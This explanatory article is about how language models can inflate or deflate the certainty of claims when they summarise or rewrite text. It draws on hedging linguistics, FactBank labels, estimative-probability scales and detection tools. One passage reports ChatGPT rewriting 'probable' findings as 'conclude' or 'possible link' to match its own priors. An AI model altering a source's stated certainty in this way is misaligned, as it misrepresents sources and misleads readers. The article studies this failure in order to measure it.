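# Keeping forecast, rumor and confirmed event distinct in model-written text

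## What separates a rumor, an allegation, a forecast and a confirmed event?

Epistemic status is the standing a text gives a claim: confirmed, reported, alleged, rumored, predicted, possible or denied. English mostly marks it with small words. "The company may buy its rival" and "the company will buy its rival" differ by one auxiliary verb, but an investor who mistakes one for the other can lose money.

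Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now pass on much of the information people read. They paraphrase documents, summarize news, write headlines, store notes and answer questions. Each task involves rewording, which can drop a word like "may" while keeping the names, the date and the price. Linguists were studying such words decades before language models made their loss a practical problem, and most of the vocabulary for discussing them comes from linguistics.

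### One purchase in six sentences

Take two invented companies, Arden and Corvo. A reader might meet Arden's purchase of Corvo in any of these forms:

- Rumor: "Word in the industry is that Arden has bought Corvo."
- Allegation: "A former Corvo director alleges that Arden secretly bought the company in March."
- Plan: "Arden has agreed to buy Corvo."
- Forecast: "Arden will probably buy Corvo within a year, an analyst said."
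- Denial: "Arden denied that it had bought Corvo."
- Confirmed event: "Arden bought Corvo on Monday, the companies register shows."

"Word in the industry is" gives no identifiable source. "Alleges" attributes the claim to someone who has not proved it, and usually introduces an accusation, which here is in the word "secretly". "Agreed to" means the agreement has been made but leaves the purchase itself in the future. In the forecast, "will" sets the time, "probably" shows how likely the event is, and "an analyst said" attributes the prediction to an analyst. "Denied" means that the claim is false according to Arden. The confirmed version uses the plain past tense without a softening word, and cites a public record that a reader could check.

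The six sentences differ in who makes the claim, how sure that person is, when the event happens, and what anyone has done to check the claim. Attribution, as in "an analyst said", covers only the first of these.

| Version | Who vouches | How sure | Time of the purchase | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rumor | nobody identifiable | unclear | past | none |
| Allegation | a former director | fully | past | none that the writer mentions |
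| Plan | the writer, for the agreement only | outcome left open | future | not yet possible |
| Forecast | an analyst | fairly | future | not yet possible |
| Denial | Arden | fully, that it did not happen | past | none that the writer mentions |
| Confirmed event | the writer, citing the register | fully | past | an official record |

The six cannot be ranked on a single scale from rumor to confirmed fact. The forecast that a total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on August 2, 2027 is more reliable than most claims about last week. The rumor about Arden is weak evidence, even though it concerns a past matter that is already settled. The director and Arden contradict each other with equal certainty, so their certainty doesn't show who is right. Wording is also a poor guide to how well a claim has been checked, since a laboratory may still write "suggests" after three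 years of checking a result, while somebody who has checked nothing writes "is".

Researchers who label texts by hand have separated some of these dimensions too. In FactA, a 2016 task in the EVALITA evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, annotators gave each mention of an event independent labels for certainty, time, and polarity (whether the text affirms or negates the event). They had no label for whether the claim had been checked, which is understandable because a sentence is poor evidence of checking. "Confirmed" can mean that a reporter has read the filing, or only that a spokesman said yes.

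### Hedges

In *Hedges*, the linguist George Lakoff (1973) used that name for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He treated membership in a category as a matter of degree, with values from zero to one. "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is unquestionably a bird, while "a chicken is sort of a bird" is true, or close to it, because a chicken is a bird to a lesser degree. "Sort of" raises the middling values and lowers the top ones. Lakoff's list of hedges, which he called far from complete, includes "roughly", "technically" and "in name only", but not "may", "probably" or "reportedly", the words on which the status of a news event usually depends.

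Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, introduced the second group of hedges. They analyzed talk among physicians in a large pediatric intensive-care unit and found a high degree of uncertainty about the medicine itself, beyond the expected ethical and emotional doubts. Wellner (2023), in *Towards a taxonomy of hedging devices in Standard German*, explains their classification. Approximators change the content of the claim. Adaptors loosen a category ("Arden more or less controls Corvo"), and rounders put a range around a number ("Arden paid roughly two billion dollars"). Shields change the speaker's relation to the claim but not its content. A plausibility shield expresses doubt ("I think", "probably", "as far as I know"), and an attribution shield moves responsibility to somebody else ("according to a former director").

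Both kinds can appear together in academic prose. The University of Oxford's *Textual Example*, a teaching page, quotes a law paper in which some cases "might be" decided in a certain way and earlier findings are "somewhat less convincing"; the "somewhat" is an approximator. The difference matters for epistemic status because a summarizer that drops "roughly" makes a price too precise, whereas one that drops "I think" leaves the price unchanged but makes the speaker appear to stand behind it. "Hedge" is now commonly used in a narrower sense, close to that of a plausibility shield, for a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may" or "appears to".

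Attribution is harder to classify because it can distance a writer from a claim or merely give credit for it, and a good enough source makes the claim more credible. In Wellner's example, "According to Zadeh, logic is fuzzy", the writer probably doesn't doubt Zadeh and is just following the rules of citation. The doubt may also belong to somebody other than the writer. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds uncertain sentences in scholarly articles and labels whether the uncertainty is the authors' own or comes from an earlier study. A summary that confuses the two can make a confident article sound doubtful by presenting somebody else's doubts as the authors' own.

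*Hedged testimony*, by the philosopher Peter van Elswyk, starts from a widely shared hypothesis that people who make a statement without a hedge signal that they know it is true. Someone who says "Arden bought Corvo" signals that they know this, and adding "I think" suspends the signal. If this is right, deleting "I think" adds a claim to knowledge that the original speaker never made.

Van Elswyk also points out that the same words do not always hedge. "I think Arden did" is a hedged answer to "Who bought Corvo?" but an unhedged report of a thought when it answers "Who do you think bought Corvo?". A program that only searches for "I think" would treat the two alike.

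Researchers disagree about why people hedge, which affects how much a "may" reveals. *Writing without conviction?* (Hyland, 1996), a study of science articles, describes hedges as a way to state claims precisely and cautiously, and with deference to colleagues who might object. On that account, some hedges are there for politeness. Other writers have proposed that hedging protects the speaker's reputation or limits their liability. Van Elswyk accepts that hedges have such effects but denies that this is their purpose. He argues that listeners would gain nothing from a device that only protected speakers, and would come to take it as a hint of deception. English also has separate phrases for self-protection, such as "this is off the record" and "don't hold me to this", which do not weaken the speaker's claim to know. He thinks hedges exist to alert the hearer to a risk.

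A single "may" may well have both motives, and a third party who has only the text often cannot tell which apply. That seems a good reason for anyone rewriting the text to keep the word. This choice comes up constantly because hedges are so common. Van Elswyk cites a measurement by Prince and colleagues of about one every fifteen seconds.

### Degrees, evidence and verbs that commit the writer

Epistemic modality is the expression of how possible, likely or certain a claim is. English expresses it with auxiliaries ("may", "might"), adverbs ("probably") and adjectives ("likely"). The range is continuous in principle, but *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2012) follows the linguist Laurence Horn in dividing it into three steps: possible, probable and certain. Ordinary phrasing supports this order, since "It is possible, and even likely, that Arden will buy Corvo" sounds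 natural, while "It is likely, and even possible, that Arden will buy Corvo" does not.

Evidentials mark how a speaker came to know something, whether by seeing it, hearing it, inferring it or being told. Saurí and Pustejovsky take the notion partly from the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald, who has compared evidentials across several hundred languages. About a quarter of the world's languages have evidentials in their grammar, and some of those require them. In Tariana, an Arawak language, the sentence "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix that shows whether the speaker saw the event, heard it, assumed it or got it from someone else. Turkish has *geldi* for "came" and *gelmiş* for "came, apparently". French newspapers use the conditional for the same purpose, so *Arden a racheté Corvo* means that Arden has bought Corvo, and *Arden aurait racheté Corvo* means that it has reportedly done so.

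English has only optional words, such as "reportedly" and "apparently", to show how a writer knows something. A sentence is still grammatical without them, so a human or machine writer can drop one without noticing.

An evidential marks the source of a claim, which is different from the writer's confidence in it, although the two often occur together. Many languages mark them separately, and a person can firmly believe hearsay. Saurí and Pustejovsky accordingly class "probably" as probable and "may" as possible, but they class "reportedly" as uncommitted, meaning that the writer passes on the claim without saying how likely it is.

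Verbs can settle a claim's status without any hedge at all. A factive verb, such as "know" or "reveal", presents what follows as true. "The director revealed that Arden had bought Corvo" commits the writer to the purchase, and "the director claimed that Arden had bought Corvo" does not. Saurí and Pustejovsky treat such verbs as carrying two judgments at once, the writer's and that of the person in the sentence:

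| Verb, as in "X … that Arden bought Corvo" | The writer's position | X's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| know | certain | certain |
| forget | certain | uncommitted |
| say | uncommitted | certain |
| suppose | uncommitted | probable |
| deny | uncommitted | certain that it did not happen |
| pretend | certain that it did not happen | certain |

Changing "said" to "knew" doesn't affect the last column, since the director is as sure as before. But the writer now agrees with the director, and anyone who checks only whether a summary reports the director correctly can easily miss that.

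Logicians call an expression F veridical if "F p" entails p, nonveridical if it does not, and antiveridical if it entails that p is false. For example, "Arden managed to buy Corvo" entails that Arden bought Corvo, "Arden hoped to buy Corvo" does not settle whether it did, and "Arden failed to buy Corvo" entails that it did not.

Computational linguists more often speak of event factuality, meaning whether a text presents an event as having happened, as possible or as not having happened. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) gives "veridicality" and "speaker commitment" as other names for the same phenomenon. The paper's title shows that factuality depends on much more than word meanings. No word in it negates the claim that he knows better than the doctors, but most readers conclude that he probably doesn't.

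The words that signal uncertainty are cues, and the part of the sentence they apply to is their scope. In "Arden, which may buy Corvo, has hired a new finance chief", the cue "may" applies only to the purchase, and the hiring is stated as fact. One cue can also fall within the scope of another. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008), in *From structure to interpretation*, compare three sentences about the British Royal Family and fire inspections of its private quarters. If the family "will continue to allow" inspections, there have been inspections. If it "will continue to refuse to allow" them, there have been none. If it "may refuse to allow" them, the reader can't tell whether there have been any. All three sentences use "allow", so the status of the inspections depends on the words before it.

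### The FactBank scheme

Saurí and Pustejovsky turned these observations into a labeling scheme and applied it by hand to 208 newswire and broadcast documents. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes the result as *FactBank 1.0* (2009), which contains 8,837 labeled events.

Each label combines a degree of certainty (CT for certain, PR for probable, PS for possible) with a polarity, marked by a plus or minus sign. CT+ means "certainly the case" and PR− means "probably not the case". CTu applies when the source knows whether the event happened but the reader cannot tell from the text, as in "John knows whether Mary came". Uu applies when the source does not know or does not commit.

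Every label belongs to a source. The author of the text is always one, and verbs such as "say" and "think" bring in others, whose views reach the reader only through the author. One of the examples in the 2008 paper is a sentence in which the newspaper *Izvestiya* said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy. Was everything OK? The leaders get CT+, *Izvestiya* gets CT− and the author of the sentence gets Uu. In their later article Saurí and Pustejovsky write the full record for an event *e* as a set of triples:

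p(e) = {⟨s, t, f⟩}

Here *s* is a source, *t* is the time at which that source takes its position (not the time of the event), and *f* is the factuality label. The notation includes *t* because sources may change their minds or just their statements, but the model that the paper goes on to build omits it.

The denial, "Arden denied that it had bought Corvo", contains two events. The author vouches for the act of denying, which gets CT+. The purchase has this record:

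{⟨Arden according to the author, t₁, CT−⟩, ⟨author, t₂, Uu⟩}

Suppose a summary changes the sentence to "Arden has not bought Corvo". Arden's position is the same, but the author's has changed from Uu to CT−. The summarizer has presented the company's denial as their own finding, even though they didn't remove any hedge such as "may" or "probably".

FactBank's annotators chose between labels by testing how a sentence could continue. "Arden has agreed to buy Corvo" can be followed by "The sale closed on Friday" or by "In May, however, it backed out". An event that allows both endings gets the uncommitted label (Uu), so the author is certain about the agreement (CT+) but uncommitted about the purchase. If a sentence says an event "will most probably" happen, a flat statement that it did not happen clashes with it, so the event gets the probable label (PR+). FactBank thus ranks a purchase under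 a signed agreement below one that an analyst guesses will happen. Most investors would rank them the other way round, with some reason. The labels record what the wording commits its author to, not the odds of the event, and experiments are needed to find out how readers interpret such wording.

Two linguistics undergraduates applied such labels fairly consistently, reaching a kappa of 0.82 on the events that both had labeled, about 30 percent of the corpus. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.) Saurí and Pustejovsky cite an earlier project in which annotators sorted statements into five levels of certainty and reached only 0.15, rising to 0.41 after stricter instructions. The tasks differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that explicit tests work better than a general feeling for how certain something sounds.

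In a sample of the disagreements, about two thirds came from real ambiguities in the text. One sentence said that authorities wanted to question a woman "who allegedly traveled with Kopp, according to an investigator". The investigator may be the source for both the authorities' wish to question her and the claim that she traveled with Kopp, or only for the second. When a rewrite loses a claim's status, the original will sometimes have left that status ambiguous.

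### Truth, the source's certainty and the model's confidence

These labels describe how a text presents an event, not whether the event happened. Saurí and Pustejovsky state that presenting an event as a fact does not make it one, and that the presentation reflects what the speaker wants others to believe, which may differ from what the speaker believes. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A person or a second language model, called an LLM judge, can therefore compare the expressed certainty of a source and a rewrite without knowing anything about the event. A rewrite that sounds surer than its source shows certainty inflation, as when "may buy" becomes "will buy". The opposite is certainty deflation.

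A language model that writes about an event adds its own confidence in the claim, which is the probability it assigns given its training and whatever it has just read. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so about 30 percent of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 30 percent are true. Faithful uncertainty expression is the match between the model's wording and its internal confidence. A model can express its uncertainty faithfully and still be poorly calibrated if its internal confidence is far from how often its claims are true.

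Suppose a trade newsletter states without qualification, "Arden has bought Corvo", but no purchase has taken place. A language model is given the newsletter. Its training data included several interviews in which Arden's chief executive ruled out buying competitors, and it assigns the claim a probability of 30 percent. The claim is false, the newsletter presents it as certain, and the model rates it as unlikely.

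If a user asks for a summary, the right sentence is "The newsletter says that Arden has bought Corvo". The claim is false, but the sentence accurately conveys the newsletter's certainty. "The newsletter says that Arden may have bought Corvo" is closer to the truth but is still a mistake, called certainty deflation, because the newsletter expressed no doubt. "Arden has bought Corvo" keeps the newsletter's certainty but drops the attribution, so the summary presents the purchase as fact. If the user asks instead whether Arden has bought Corvo, the model's own estimate becomes relevant, and a good answer would be that a newsletter says so but the claim is doubtful.

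## What do readers take from words like may, likely and reportedly?

FactBank's labels record what a sentence commits its writer to. A reader deciding whether to sell shares in Corvo, for example, needs to know how likely the purchase is, and often has only the wording to go on. Two careful people can infer very different likelihoods from the same word.

In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates told senior US officials that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recalls that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favor of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

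Kent responded with a chart of five grades between certainty and impossibility, each with a range of odds and some accepted synonyms. He wanted analysts to keep "possible", "may", "might" and "could" for events that were neither certain nor ruled out, when they could not estimate the odds. He also wanted them never to modify "possible", which would have ruled out phrases like "serious possibility". He knew that people also use "possible" for low odds, somewhere below 40 or 20 percent. So "Arden may buy Corvo" can mean that the purchase is improbable, or that nobody has worked out the odds.

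Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called poets, objected that assigning fixed odds to words gave them a false precision. He conceded that readers who shared this view would miss his precision no matter how hard he tried, and his chart never became official.

### Three scales for the same words

US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203, sets out seven grades of likelihood and the terms analysts should use for each. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own seven-step scale. The table compares both with Kent's chart and with the median answers from a survey of ordinary readers, which *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022)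 reproduces. All figures are percentages, and brackets show where a scale or the survey used a different phrase.

| Wording | Kent | ODNI, ICD 203 | IPCC | Readers' median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| almost certain | 87–99 | 95–99 | 99–100 (virtually certain) | 95 |
| very likely | 87–99 (highly likely) | 80–95 | 90–100 | 90 (highly likely) |
| likely | 63–87 | 55–80 | 66–100 | 70 |
| about even | 40–60 | 45–55 | 33–66 | 50 |
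| unlikely | 20–40 | 20–45 | 0–33 | 20 |
| very unlikely | 2–12 (almost certainly not) | 5–20 | 0–10 | 5 (highly unlikely) |
| almost no chance | no separate grade | 1–5 | 0–1 (exceptionally unlikely) | 2 |

An event with a 60 percent chance is "likely" in a US intelligence report but not in an IPCC report. The IPCC's upper categories all extend to 100 percent, so a finding with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A summary that copies "likely" from either kind of document loses the word's definition unless it also gives the numerical range.

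ICD 203 separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A sentence such as "We have low confidence that an attack is very likely" would leave many readers unsure whether to worry. Under the directive, analysts should separately describe the quality and credibility of their sources.

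That separation helps with "reportedly", which isn't on any of the three scales. "Arden has reportedly bought Corvo" could rest on a leaked contract or on gossip, and a reader can't assign it a sensible probability without knowing which.

It is unclear how closely analysts follow the official scale. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls the scale restrictive and cumbersome, and describes debates over whether to use "likely" or "very likely" when the choice would have made no difference to the customer.

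### How far readers differ

Disagreement over what some of these words mean extends beyond Kent's board. Wark reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. They mostly agreed about "probable" and "likely", but not about "possible" or many of the verb forms, which include "may" and "could".

In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked members of the public what probabilities they took from sentences in an IPCC report. The answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the official range, and "very unlikely" a higher one. They also differed widely from one another, partly according to their politics and their views on climate change. Putting the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.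 In 2014, Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger experiment across 24 countries and 17 languages.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tried to keep readers' own opinions from affecting their answers. They showed 94 people in the United States sentences about strangers, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today", and asked how likely Sonia thinks rain is, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Averaged over 14 expressions, two people picked at random would give the same number only about 18 percent of the time. But the most common answers rose in the expected order, from expressions like "very unlikely" to ones like "almost certain".

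These words are vague, but readers still learn something from them. In the survey behind the table, the median answer for "likely" was 70, with a spread of about 11 points either way. If a rewrite drops "likely" and the reader takes the statement as certain, their estimate will be 30 points above that median, well beyond the usual disagreement over the word.

### How language models read the same words

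Language models also have to interpret these words when they summarize a report or act on a hedged note. Belem and colleagues put their questions to ten models as well. Seven agreed with the human answers better than the average participant did, because the models tended to give the answers that people gave most often. GPT-4's number matched a randomly chosen person's about 24 percent of the time, and the highest rate possible with a single number for each expression was 28 percent.

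Belem and colleagues then replaced the statements about strangers' pets and flights with statements of general knowledge, some of them false. The task was still to rate how sure the speaker was. If Maria believes it is likely that Lima is the capital of Peru, her certainty should be rated the same as if she had named the wrong city. But the six best models rated the speaker's certainty 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People's ratings differed much less. The models' own estimates of whether a claim was true apparently affected their ratings of the speaker's certainty.

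This can change how certain a claim sounds after a model rewrites it. In June 2024 the same researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each saying that scientists believed a claim was "probable", and asked for headlines. When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, the headline began "Study Suggests Possible Link". The first headline expressed more certainty than "probable" and the second expressed less, in line with ChatGPT's priors.

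Many readers would welcome the second change, since vaccines don't cause autism, but they can't tell that ChatGPT, not the scientists, added the extra doubt. A separate sentence explaining that other evidence contradicts the study would have served them better.

Those models are now old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) covers 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It asked each model to put a number on eleven expressions and compared the results with an older synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but generally gave higher numbers, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was again at "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. Neither average describes a typical person well, because people tend to read "possible"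 as either close to zero or close to 50.

This kind of mismatch can mislead both when a model reads these words and when it writes them. A model that treats "possible" as an even chance may paraphrase it with a stronger word. If a model calls side effects "unlikely" but uses the word for a higher probability than the patient assumes, the patient will feel safer than the model's estimate justifies.

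Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word that fitted, and later asked what number that word stood for. On average, the two numbers differed by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and by more than 25 for four small models, a larger error than answering 50 every time would give. A chain of small models that translates probabilities into words and back could therefore lose most of the information.

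Petridis and colleagues presented the words without a speaker or a claim, so their results don't show whether newer models' own views still affect how they interpret what a speaker said. The 2024 finding remains the direct evidence on that point.

A model can use a word differently from how it reads it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a value to each expression of confidence in GPT-4o's answers to science questions, based on how often the answers containing it were right. "Very likely" came out at 0.36, compared with 0.85 in human ratings, and "I think" came out at 0.71, compared with 0.63. Taken literally, these values mean GPT-4o was more likely to be right when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "very likely". But three quite different phrases share the value of 0.36, probably because there were too few examples to tell them apart, so the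 individual figures deserve little weight.

### What happens when the marker is missing

A text can mislead without containing a false statement. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues showed this for headlines in *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (2014). One of their articles reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year after falling for a decade, so a headline about the rise was accurate but misleading. Such headlines affected what people remembered and inferred, even though the full article contained the information needed to correct them. Ecker and colleagues argue that a headline influences how people read the rest of the article, and that readers then struggle to revise their first impression. However, their headlines changed the emphasis of a story rather than the certainty of a claim.

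Experiments with AI answers bear more directly on what happens when a hedge is lost. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments published in 2025 and 2026 by two other groups, led by Wu and Guingrich, as evidence that people change their beliefs more when a model sounds more confident. It also cites evidence that confident wording makes people rely on a model too much. Petridis and colleagues summarize work by Mark Steyvers and others in which users overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, and longer explanations raised their confidence whether or not the answers were right.

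In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance and helped people judge which answers were correct. Do and Geyer's own experiment suggests why a developer might still prefer to leave the doubt out. They gave 148 people AI-written answers that contained some doubtful details, and participants trusted the system more when it removed those details or made them vague than when it highlighted them. Removing a doubtful claim is honest enough. Keeping the claim and removing only the doubt might also please readers, though Do and Geyer did not test that, and it would leave readers worse informed.

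Distrusting AI does not seem to protect readers much. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) had both AI summaries and user reviews to read, and mostly said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as participants ranked the summaries as more influential.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian, then had them read an accurate or misleading AI-written summary and take a memory test. According to the Taiwanese outlet SUN Media's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), 331 people took part and read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video. People who read an accurate summary got 83.6 percent of the key details right, compared with 44.8 percent for those who read a misleading one. Telling people that AI had written the summary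 made no difference.

The misleading summaries contained factual errors. Sim, Eiger and Kohno did not test summaries that described the event correctly but dropped a "may" or a "reportedly", so the fall to 44.8 percent does not measure the effect of losing a hedge. In a separate part of the work, they had AI systems summarize such videos, and those failures were also factual. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 19 of 20 summaries left out the collision.

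Other results on factual errors are mixed. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors in an AI-written report can distort memory of an incident. But in an experiment covered in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than no misinformation, a difference that could have been chance. A misleading conversation with a chatbot clearly increased false memories.

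If a summary can change what people remember seeing, it might also change what they remember reading, including how certain the original wording was, though this is a guess. Most people who read a summary of a news story never see the original, so they have no memory of the word "may" for the summary to distort.

### Whether readers skip or forget hedges

Perhaps omitting "may" matters little because readers overlook the word or soon forget it. Experiments with warning labels on news headlines give this some support. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), some people said they had seen no labels when they had, and others reported labels they had not been shown. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90 percent of participants noticed that there were labels, but soon afterwards they could recall only 60 percent of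 the labeled headlines.

People also remember sources poorly. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that when people recognized an idea from an earlier session, they remembered whether it was their own or an AI's in only about 39 percent of cases. If that is any guide, many readers will remember that Arden bought Corvo but forget that a former director said so. Fuzzy-trace theory, which *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) summarizes, predicts this, because it holds that people remember the gist of a text longer than its exact details.

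A warning label sits beside the headline, however, whereas a hedge such as "may" is part of the sentence and changes its meaning. Readers could well take the gist of "Arden may buy Corvo" to be that a purchase is possible, and then they might remember the doubt even after forgetting the exact word. None of these experiments measured how long people remember a "may" or a "reportedly".

In experiments on AI wording, people relied less on answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...", which is evidence against the claim that readers skip hedges. They responded as they read, which is when many decisions get made. If an investor reads "will buy" on Monday, sells and loses money, a "may" could have prevented the sale, even if she would have forgotten the word by Friday.

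## How can a change in certainty be measured?

To find out how often language models turn "may buy" into "will buy", researchers have to compare thousands of rewrites with their sources, too many to check by hand. The automatic scores they already use for summaries mostly measure whether two texts have the same content, and a rewrite that drops a "may" keeps nearly all of the source's content.

### Why ordinary scores miss the error

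The oldest scores for comparing a rewrite with its source count shared words. If the source is "Arden may buy Corvo next year", the unfaithful rewrite "Arden will buy Corvo next year" keeps five of its six words. The faithful paraphrase "It is possible that Arden acquires Corvo in the coming twelve months" keeps only the two names, so a word count ranks it far below the unfaithful one. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) report in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* that such scores usually agree only weakly with human judgment.

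Newer scores compare meanings. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates how similar the two lists are, with 1 meaning a complete match. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raise or lower the certainty of 400 scientific findings while changing as little else as possible. The median edit was two words for the stronger versions and three or four for the weaker ones, and the median similarity to the original stayed close to 1 for both. This showed that the findings were otherwise the same, as the researchers wanted, but it also shows that a similarity score barely changes when certainty does.

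Factuality checks look more promising. Koupaee and colleagues count a summary as faithful only if the source entails it, and "Arden may buy Corvo" does not entail "Arden will buy Corvo", so a perfect check would catch the change from "may" to "will". But they also report that existing checks, including those that use an LLM judge, miss a large portion of errors. A check against general knowledge instead of the source will also miss any inflated claim that happens to be true.

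### Word lists and annotated cues

The simplest method designed to measure this uses a list of hedges. A program searches the source and the rewrite for words on the list and flags the pair if only one contains any. This takes almost no computation, and anyone can see which word caused a flag. Researchers test how well a list identifies real hedges by using it on texts in which people have marked the hedges by hand.

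*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known collection of this kind, more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Linguists marked each cue as the smallest unit that expresses the doubt, and its scope as the largest stretch of the sentence the cue could apply to. In "These findings that may be from an acute pneumonia include minimal bronchiectasis", the scope of "may" ends at "pneumonia", so the bronchiectasis (widened airways) is a plain finding. A rewrite that applied "may" to the bronchiectasis would be wrong, but a check against a word list would miss the error because both texts contain "may".

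Cues are also ambiguous. The linguists counted "or" as a hedge in 98 percent of its uses in the radiology reports, where it typically separates two possible diagnoses, but in only 9 percent of its uses in abstracts, so a list of cues that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. "Appear" is a hedge in "the treatment appears to work" but not in a sentence about larvae that appear two days late. "Cannot be excluded" contains a negative word but expresses a possibility.

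The usual measure of success is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) with recall (the share of real items that get flagged). A perfect score is 1, or 100 on a percentage scale. Vincze and colleagues used F1 to compare their two annotators, and the score for abstracts was 91 on negation cues and 79 on hedges. For the exact scope of hedges in full papers, it was only 62.5. Hedges are harder for both people and programs because there are more possible cue words and a smaller share of their uses are real hedges.

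In 2010, 23 teams competed to find such cues automatically. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) reports a best F1 of 86.4 for identifying uncertain sentences in biology papers and 60.2 in Wikipedia, where the cues were "weasel words" such as "some people claim". Finding both the cue and its scope was the hardest task, with a best score of 57.3. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because a system got no credit unless it matched the cue and both ends of the scope exactly. Wrongly including a citation in the scope therefore counted as a complete miss.

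Patterns of several words work better than single cues, and they still perform about as well as trained models. The system that Ningrum and colleagues built for scholarly articles has 89 patterns and also looks for phrases that cancel a cue. For example, "No evidence to support this hypothesis" contains the word "hypothesis" but doesn't count as uncertain. On 975 sentences, the system's accuracy was 80.8 percent, compared with 79.9 percent for RoBERTa, the best of four smaller language models trained for the task, a difference of about nine sentences. The chat models in the comparison, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are too old to show how a current chat model would perform.

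### Which cues can a list cover?

All of these systems analyze one text at a time. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that uses word lists to compare a source with the note that an AI system stores about it. In the paper's opening example, the source is "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and the note states as fact that Alice became an administrator on a certain date. The program matches each sentence of the note to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, then checks whether the source contains a negation, condition, hedge, attribution or date that the note lacks. If it can't find a matching source sentence, it labels the note uncheckable and does not pass it.

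Kwon tested four of the lists on documents that other researchers had annotated, including BioScope and a collection of political news, and kept the test documents separate from those used to improve the lists.

| Type of cue | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Condition | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedge | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

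Negation comes out best because English has a small, stable set of explicit ways to say "not". Kwon searched the development documents for missing terms and kept a term only if it fired at least ten times and at least 60 percent of the sentences it newly caught were real cases. Three negation terms passed this test, which raised recall from 0.88 to 0.94, and then there was nothing left to add. (The annotations mostly leave out indirect negation such as "lack" and "fail to", so the list is nearly complete only for explicit words.)

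The same search raised recall from 0.47 to 0.66 for hedges and from 0.42 to 0.49 for attribution, but the program still missed many cases. Speakers can always find another way to signal doubt or hearsay. The program missed "overheard", "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is", and adding those terms would not help it catch other unlisted ones. Kwon demonstrated this by writing a set of unusual phrasings and adding forty terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25 to 92 percent, but it was only 14 percent on a second set written afterwards.

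A language model can detect phrasings that are missing from a word list. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether it contained a hedge or an attribution, and which words showed this. The program discarded any answer that quoted words not in the sentence. On 200 sentences for each task, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for hedges and from 0.45 to 0.60 for attribution, while precision stayed about the same.

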